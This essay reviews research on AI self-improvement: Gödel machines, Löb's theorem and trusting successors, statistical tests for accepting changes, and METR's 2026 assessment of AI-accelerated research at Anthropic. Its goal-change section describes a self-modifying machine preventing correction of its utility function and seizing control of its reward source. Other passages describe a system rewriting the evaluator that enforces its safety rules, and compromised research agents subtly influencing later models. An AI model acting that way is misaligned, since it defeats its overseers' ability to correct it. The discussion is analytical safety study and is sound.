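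So the machine doesn't take a small gain that would prevent a larger one later. But "optimal" only means better than continuing to search, given the axioms. A much better program might exist that the searcher would never find. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one axiom is that the machine's memory never fails, the machine could prove that deleting its backups is an improvement.

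### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Most improvements to AI systems depend on facts that nobody knows how to write as axioms. For example, a program that tunes the learning rate may find that 0.002 gives a lower loss than 0.001. That result depends on the details of the training text and the network, and no one can currently derive it from a description of them.

Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can describe uncertainty. They might state only that the environment belongs to some broad set of possibilities, and the machine can then prove theorems about expected rewards. He adds that researchers already prove many theorems about learning in uncertain environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such proofs depend on arbitrary assumptions about prior probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

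For example, suppose a new routine has a 30% chance of adding 1 point a day for 100 days. Otherwise it loses 1 point on the first day, and the machine drops it. The expected gain from trying it is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 1, or 29.3 points, and the machine could prove this. But the proof relies on the 30% figure in the axioms. If the true chance is below about 1%, trying the routine loses points on average.

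In this example, the machine proves that an experiment is worth running. Schmidhuber expects Gödel machines to do this by rewriting the problem solver so that it performs experiments and uses the results. That makes the design more plausible, but it also means that much of the improvement would still come from experiments.

Finding the proofs is difficult too. The initial searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. The search takes roughly as many steps as the successful program would need on its own, divided by that program's share. This makes the search about a million times longer if the program is 20 bits long, and about 10³⁰ times longer if it is 100 bits long. A computer that had run a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷ steps.

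Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher, which could remove most of this delay. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher. Designers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, though he leaves open which ones a practical machine would need.

Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given standard of performance. Given any program X, one can build a successor that first runs X and then, if X finishes, behaves like a successor that meets the standard. If a successor that never responds fails the standard, this one meets it exactly when X finishes. A program that could judge every successor could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

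But a designer doesn't need to judge every possible successor. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can ignore changes it can't prove useful, and that it only has to show which of two utilities is higher. It might easily prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time needed to install the change, without calculating either utility. This seems right, and it suggests that proof is most practical for showing that a change preserves a program's results. For example, an engineer can prove that a new method of multiplying matrices gives the same products as the old one, and then time both.

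Schmidhuber also says that if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. This is much less convincing, because people adopt changes without proof all the time, after trying them. His earlier method, the success-story algorithm, also worked by trial, undoing any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory, but the success-story algorithm is the one he credits with solving a complex task.

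### Which goal should judge a change of goal?

The Gödel machine can rewrite all of its program p, including its utility function. Chen and colleagues use the term "open-ended" only for systems that change how they judge or produce improvements, with no fixed outside anchor. The danger is that a system might give itself an easier goal.

Schmidhuber's machine evaluates a proposed change to its goal with its present utility function, so it can change its goal only if the change is better by the old goal. Suppose such a machine earns a point for each parcel it delivers, and delivers 100 a day. A rewrite that instead awarded a million points a day for doing nothing would end the deliveries and lose 100 points a day by the present function, so the machine should reject it. If the machine used the new function to evaluate the rewrite, it would count a gain of a million points a day and should switch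 at once.

The same rule would preserve a designer's mistakes. If the designer forgot to subtract points for broken parcels, correcting the function would make the machine work more carefully and deliver fewer parcels. That would lower its score under the current function, so the machine would have no reason to make the correction and some reason to prevent it.

The rule also does not prevent every kind of cheating. Schmidhuber's usual utility function adds up reward signals that reach the machine from outside. If the machine could take control of their source, it would receive more reward without changing its utility function. To rule this out, the utility function would have to refer to the parcels themselves, which is much harder to put into axioms.

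### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

A successor that plans better will do things that the present system hasn't thought of. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection". Their work is summarised in *New report* (2015) from MIRI, a research institute that studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. They argue that a system can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses. They doubt that real systems will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but consider proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

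Suppose a parent system and its successor reason in the same formal theory, T, and the successor acts only after proving in T that the action will achieve the goal. The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code. But it can't conclude that the successor's actions will achieve the goal unless it can also prove that whatever T proves is true.

Löb's theorem prevents this. Write □P for "T proves P". Then:

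if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes, for example, the sentence "If T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true." But T can prove that sentence only if it can also prove the conjecture.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T has no proof of P. But T has no proof of P exactly when adding "P is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

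*The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* sets out what this means for a parent. Let b stand for the successor taking a certain action, and G for achieving the goal. From the successor's code, the parent can prove b → □(b → G). To get from there to b → G, it needs:

□(b → G) → (b → G)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where T already proves b → G. The parent would therefore have to prove for itself that each action was good, and so would gain nothing from the successor's better planning.

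The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that each system in the resulting chain reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. For instance, a designer could start with ordinary arithmetic, add an axiom that everything arithmetic proves is true, then add a similar axiom about the enlarged theory, and so on until there were ten added axioms. A system that started with all ten could approve ten generations of successors, each with one fewer axiom than its parent. But the successors were supposed to become more capable, and the added axioms would run out.

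This problem also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber says that a proof of the target theorem covers all the later self-changes that a switch leads to. But if the new program will keep changing itself whenever it finds a proof, showing that those changes will be good seems to require the step that Löb's theorem blocks. A change that only makes the program run faster may avoid the problem, because the machine can compare two versions that would make the same choices.

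### Ways around the obstacle

Some solutions limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions using it only to find proofs, without letting it act. The parent could then check each proof itself, which is usually much easier than finding one. Another option is to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while what it learns becomes very powerful. These limits could leave plenty of room for improvement, but they exclude changes to the part that approves them.

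Other solutions change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions in which an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, without any falling below a chosen level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid this. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve the problem by itself, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

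*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* denies that there is a problem to solve. One can accept Löb's theorem and still think that trust never needed this kind of proof. People trust a calculator without proving that arithmetic is sound, and a designer could simply believe that a successor's theory is true. But if the parent acts only on what it can prove, such a belief has no effect until somebody changes the parent's rule for acting.

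The most popular way to avoid this obstacle is to reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A system that needs only to be fairly confident in its successor may therefore not face the obstacle. Armstrong didn't show that such a system would trust its successor, and Demski and colleagues try to fill this gap. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, so that the properties repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

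Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, with an action for every situation. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan could produce the same outward behaviour without it. If success depends only on outward behaviour, the agent can't do strictly better by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its future actions isn't really trusting anyone.

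Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes each choice separately, which is more realistic but can lead to worse results. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a probability q that its other choice is green, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below one third, it will press red, although two greens would pay more, so it would have a reason to modify itself. To prove that it won't, they first assume that these coordination problems never arise, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then begin to replace this assumption with more realistic ones, and present all their results as sketches.

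### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) asks what a system must contain before it can direct its own modification. It starts from John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones. His self-reproducing machine carried its own blueprint, which it followed to build a copy and also duplicated for the copy to carry.

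Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation. In their model, a program recovers its own source code, simulates that code for at most T steps, evaluates the simulation and outputs a modified program, which repeats the process. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that programs with access to their own code can exist.

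They prove that, under two hypotheses, a system capable of "complete directed self-modification" must contain a full description of itself and a part that can expand that description. The first hypothesis is self-containment, meaning nothing outside the system supplies its code. The second is directedness, meaning the system computes each modification itself rather than mutating at random. Self-modification is complete if the system can write any content into any part of its code and keep this ability afterwards.

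If the system can make any edit to its code, it can make the empty one, which requires it to output all of its code unchanged. A finite program can't contain a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, because the copy would be as long as the whole program. The system must therefore store a shorter description of its code and rebuild the code from that.

This is a sensible result about editing, but it establishes little about improvement. A system can become much better without being able to rewrite every part of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents changed only their harness, not the model's weights, and still solved many more tasks. The theorem also no longer applies if an agent gives up self-containment, which it can do simply by reading its code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues would correctly say that such an agent still depends on outside support, but it's hard to see why reading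 a file should stop it from improving.

They also prove that their self-modifying programs can eventually reach any source code, including bad code. That proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it doesn't show what a selective system would become. Even so, they use it to warn that a safety rule stored in code the system can rewrite has no absolute protection, because the system can also rewrite the evaluator that enforces the rule. A guaranteed rule would have to be stored where the system can't change it.

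Their barrier to foresight applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no evaluator can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues avoid this limit by simulating programs for only T steps, so the simulation always finishes. But this amounts to running a test inside the machine, and the test will miss any fault that first appears after step T.

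An outside reward can replace the internal evaluator. Zhang and colleagues say that this external selection avoids the foresight barrier but makes the system dependent on an outside judge. It avoids the barrier by using observed results instead of predictions. This doesn't give certainty about untested cases either, but the loop can continue without certainty because it only needs to favour better successors more often than worse ones.

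### Statistical tests instead of proof

According to Zhang and colleagues, the practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine have replaced its guarantees with statistical estimates. The Huxley Gödel Machine, for example, estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will perform. Another system, STOP, evaluates rewrites by their performance on outside benchmarks.

Proof has an advantage over testing when a system makes a very large number of changes. If each of a billion tested changes had a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm, about a thousand would be harmful. If each change were instead proved harmless, none would do harm as long as the axioms were true and the proofs valid.

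A series of tests can also keep the total risk low if it becomes stricter as it goes on. Suppose a designer wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help on average, however many changes the system proposes. The designer can allow the k-th test an error rate of:

δₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

These rates add up to 5% even over an endless series, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and all but the first term cancel.

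Each test runs the old and new versions on the same n tasks, and accepts the new one if its success rate is higher by at least t. If the new version is really no better, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of accepting it at no more than e^(−nt²/2). The number of tasks needed is therefore:

n = (2/t²) × ln(1/δₖ)

With t set at 5 percentage points, this gives:

| Proposed change | Error rate allowed | Tasks needed |
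|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | about 3,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | about 9,800 |
| Billionth | 5 in 10²⁰ | about 35,600 |

Small gains are a bigger problem than a long series of changes. The billionth test needs only about 12 times as many tasks as the first. But to accept a lead of half a percentage point, each test would need 100 times as many tasks, or about 300,000 for the first change. A loop whose improvements get smaller will therefore need more and more tasks to confirm each one.

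The calculation also assumes that each test uses a fresh random sample of the work the successor will do. If the system reuses tasks, later changes can become fitted to them, as may have happened to the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, and the error rates no longer hold. A system that relied on such tests for long would need a steady supply of new tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers.

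## Which loops would make self-improvement continue and accelerate, and do they exist now?

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a learner in a closed system, which gets nothing from outside once it has started, could master any capability under three conditions. Its feedback must be informative enough and aligned with what people outside the system want, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power to use both.

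Schaul's closed system is less restricted than closed self-training, because it may contain a source of feedback that the learner doesn't control. A chess program that plays against itself is an example. The rules determine who won each game, the designers wanted a program that wins, and enough varied games will cover most of the positions the program needs to learn.

Schaul's conditions help diagnose failing loops. R-Zero's majority votes became less accurate as training went on, so its feedback was drifting out of alignment, while Zenil's closed learner got feedback with no information in it. It is less clear that meeting the conditions guarantees success. Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran the same tests as the full system but hardly improved, because it couldn't go back after a bad change. CARE-31B's training collapsed under one method even though its corrections were accurate.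 So a learner also needs a procedure that turns good feedback into lasting gains. Schaul could answer that these learners didn't have "enough" of something on his list, but if "enough" means whatever a particular learner needs to succeed, his claim is nearly true by definition.

The condition about experience is hard to meet for questions about the physical world, because debate among language models cannot replace measurement. AI research is unusual because much of what a developer wants to know is about what happens on computers. A system with enough chips can discover that a learning rate of 0.002 works better than 0.001 without any other contact with the world. This is one reason to expect self-improvement to get further in AI research than in fields such as drug design.

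A system can meet all three conditions without its improvement accelerating. The chess program can meet them and improve for years, but it never gets better at designing chess programs, and its gains shrink as it approaches perfect play. Improvement accelerates only if each gain helps produce the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it.

### How strong the feedback has to be

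Suppose a company's AI systems do all of its research on a fixed number of chips. Let S be the capability of its software and R the total amount of research done so far. If each doubling of R yields r doublings of S, then S is proportional to R^r.

To double S, the systems must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But if research speed is proportional to capability, the systems doing that research now work twice as fast. Each doubling time is therefore the previous one multiplied by:

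2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. Doublings get faster if r is 1.2 (a factor of 0.89) and slower if r is 0.8 (a factor of 1.19). The first doubling in the table takes six months. In the last column, two of those months are testing that nobody can shorten.

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.2, with two months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
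| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 7.1 months | 5.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 5th | 12.0 months | 3.8 months | 4.5 months |
| 10th | 28.5 months | 2.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 20th | 161 months | 0.7 months | 2.4 months |

Without testing, the first ten doublings take just over three years at r = 1.2 and more than twelve at r = 0.8. The feedback is amplifying in both cases, since every gain makes the systems better researchers, but at r = 0.8 the work gets harder faster than the researchers improve. I. J. Good's argument therefore requires both a machine that can design a better machine and a value of r that stays above 1 for long enough to matter.

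Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months at r = 1.2. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to how much a program can do on a fixed set of chips, and r will presumably fall as software approaches that limit. The calculation is useful for predicting the direction of change while r stays roughly constant. Even the direction is hard to predict, because an estimate of r that was uncertain by only 20% either way could include both an explosion and a slowdown.

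### Does testing set a speed limit?

One objection to an intelligence explosion is that nobody can rely on a successor before testing it exhaustively in the real world, which takes time. A faster designer would still have to wait just as long to see whether customers return a product.

In the table, two months of fixed testing keep the doubling time from falling below two months, which rules out capability doubling in a day. The first ten doublings take 45 months instead of 38. But doubling every two months would still multiply capability by 64 in a year, so the fixed delay wouldn't make the process slow by ordinary standards.

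The delay may grow as successors become more capable, though. A developer who wants to see how a successor's month-long project turns out may have to wait a month, and longer for a project that lasts a year. Small gains also take more tasks to confirm than large ones. If testing time kept growing in this way, it could stop the acceleration altogether. But a company can start work on the next version while it is still testing the last one, if it accepts that the results may force it to discard some of that work.

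A company can also use a model for research before it finishes testing the model for public release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic hasn't released the models behind its recent acceleration. Exhaustive testing would then delay customers' access more than the self-improvement loop.

This shortcut is risky. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that research agents inside AI companies have access to the most sensitive code, data and models. They warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. An undetected fault in the agent could presumably do the same without an attacker, so a company that took the shortcut to save two months might pass the fault on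 to every later version.

### Can software improve without more chips?

The calculation assumed a fixed number of chips, so it describes what people call a software-only acceleration. The argument for one is that better algorithms make each AI researcher more capable and can also let the same chips run more copies of it. New algorithms can spread through a company in days, while new chip factories take years to build. If research depends mainly on thinking and writing code, progress could accelerate long before anyone builds more hardware.

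The main reason for doubt is that AI researchers also need chips for experiments. A million brilliant researchers with one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. How much this matters depends on how easily a company can replace experiments with thinking, for example by running ten well-chosen tests instead of a hundred careless ones.

Economists describe this with a formula for the pace of research, Y, in terms of labour, L, and compute for experiments, C:

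Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three equal 1 at the start, and the halves give labour and compute equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one can replace the other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like cars and drivers, if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, √(LC). The next table shows how the pace of research changes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

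| Labour | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | no limit | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, no increase in labour can more than double the pace of research, but if σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds research up thirtyfold. Whether AI progress will explode can therefore depend on σ, which most people debating the question have never tried to measure.

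In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. They fitted two statistical models to data on staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first, which used total research compute, labour and compute came out as substitutes. The second accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, because a company with 100 times as much compute can run no more full-sized experiments than before if each one also needs 100 times as much. In this model, labour and compute came out as complements.

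The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need full-size experiments. The data also cover only four companies over ten years, and AI did not do a large share of the research during that time. The need for full-size experiments may also vary by the type of work. A researcher can test a change to the harness with very little compute, while some effects of a new training method may appear only in a large model.

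In a second, slower loop, better models earn money that pays for the chips to train still better models. This loop doesn't need σ to be high. It can sustain progress but is unlikely to produce a sudden jump, because building factories and power stations and finding customers takes time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about whether an amplifying loop exists now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Before then, most of the public evidence was companies' statements about themselves.

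According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent from August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

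METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted one growth rate to models from before October 2025 and another to later ones. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old rate.

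The result depends a good deal on choices that reasonable people could make differently.

| Way of estimating the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| Other choices in the same analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and mean that the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also raises the possibility that the period before October 2025 was unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

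Much of the evidence for acceleration depends on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

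A jump and a faster rate have different implications. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model then adds an extra 15 at once. Progress that year will be 30 points, but the next year's may be 15 again. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the faster pace should last. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards 1.63 times the old one. They thought this fitted the data quite well and agreed that a jump alone did not. The graph has too few points to decide between this version and METR's, but the rate has gone up in both.

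### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this figure substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's two guesses into a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7 times, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. They say this level of acceleration surprised them, although they were already known for expecting fast progress.

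Ruling out one explanation doesn't show that AI was the cause. Anthropic might have had more compute for experiments, hired better people or found an unusually good idea. METR may well have evidence against these explanations, but Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the redacted parts. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

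In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

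A twelvefold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with what staff told METR in interviews, which was that AI mostly assists people and seldom works fully on its own. If part of a job gets no faster, the whole job can't speed up by more than 1 divided by that part's original share. For example, someone who used to spend a fifth of their time deciding what to do, and still takes as long over it, can become at most five times as productive. For a true twelvefold speed-up, work that AI doesn't accelerate must have taken up less than a twelfth of the job, or AI must be helping with the decisions too.

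Cotra argues that the number is still about right. Capability grows through both software and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, and overall progress became twice as fast while compute kept growing at its old pace, software progress must have become three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, its progress must have become 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

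Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour, so for research to have sped up 2 to 3 times, labour must have increased 4 to 9 times. The faster pace has also used up easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed to maintain it. She therefore estimates that labour has increased about ten times, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

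Her first step is solid, and explains why a modest change in overall progress could require a large change in how researchers work. The second step is much less reliable. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same 2-to-3-fold increase in software progress would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. At 0.3 it would take 10 to 39 times as much. And if labour and compute were complements, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could triple the pace, so either METR's estimate would be too high or something else would have contributed. Because the result depends so heavily on these assumptions, its agreement with a Slack poll isn't strong confirmation of either.

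Lines of code give another rough indication. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. In a Cobb–Douglas model that weights coding and all other work equally, making only coding eight times as productive raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If coding is really only four times as productive, because the new code is longer or worse, the factor falls to √4, or 2.

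Thomas Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate is for a researcher's output, and by Cotra's reasoning, doubling that output would speed up overall progress by well under a factor of two.

A company could measure the effect more directly by randomly choosing some research teams to work without its newest models for a month. This would be expensive and unpopular with the teams, but it would separate the contribution of AI from that of new staff and good ideas, which no survey can do.

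### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers of the public version therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis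 in the coming weeks, including how it measured up against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

That policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic therefore has to measure its own acceleration, and the result affects what it must do next.

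In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

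The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was surprisingly firm. Only someone with access to the private figures, such as an outside reviewer, could notice this.

METR isn't a fully independent check either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed this and noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. If dependence on Anthropic did bias METR, the direction isn't obvious. A company might want investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed if it is preparing to sell shares,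 but might not if it is close to its own safety threshold.

Other developers disclose even less. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether METR's findings at Anthropic are typical.

### Progress on messy work

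AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, where a program or a model can grade the answer. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones. We would expect this limit if loops work best where results are easy to check. A company that trains models on automatically graded problems will improve them at such problems, which also make up most of its benchmarks.

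Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks have become badly misleading about real work. Using data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that the tasks models can reliably handle there are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in its own research with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons implied.

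Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's assessment, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. The two companies may differ. AI could also speed up research a lot while completing only short tasks, if there are enough of them and people join them together. But Naam's evidence counts against reading METR's 1.9 as the rate at which AI is getting better at research as a whole.

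Some of Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude is also improving at less well-specified work. Tom's Hardware reports the company's claim that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speed test has an excellent automatic measure, so it doesn't show whether models are improving at messy work. The coding success rate is more relevant, but Anthropic defined the tasks and judged the results, and even a vague coding request usually ends in a program that someone can run.

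### Is the loop sustaining itself?

If METR is right, Anthropic has amplifying feedback, because its models help it build better models sooner. That doesn't show that r is above 1. If AI suddenly gave a company ten times as much research labour and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would speed up at once, then slow down again as the company used up the easier ideas. In the first year, this could look much like the beginning of an explosion.

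Anthropic was also adding chips and people throughout, so a doubling in the pace of progress can't be put directly into the formula for doubling times, which assumes that only software changes. Data from several more six-month periods would be more informative. If the pace keeps rising while hardware and staff grow no faster than before, the feedback is probably strong enough to sustain the acceleration for now. A pace that settles at twice the old rate would suggest that growing difficulty is offsetting the extra help.

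Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to reach the level of what they call a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that level, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

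Her condition is the point in dispute. METR looked for reasons it might fail and, in the passage that thezvi quotes, reports no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next twelve months. This is evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models, at least for the near future, because METR saw internal data that Whitfill and Wu did not have. But METR also says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and that it isn't confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the details, so outside economists can't use them to estimate σ or r.

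### Who chooses what to research?

AI could also speed up every part of the work except choosing its direction, which people would still do. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Sarma and colleagues write that no system disclosed by any company sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning, and says it is making strong progress.

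AI may be unable to learn to choose a direction because the job has no outcome measure, or the measure may exist but be slow. If it is only slow, more data and cleverer experiments should eventually solve the problem.

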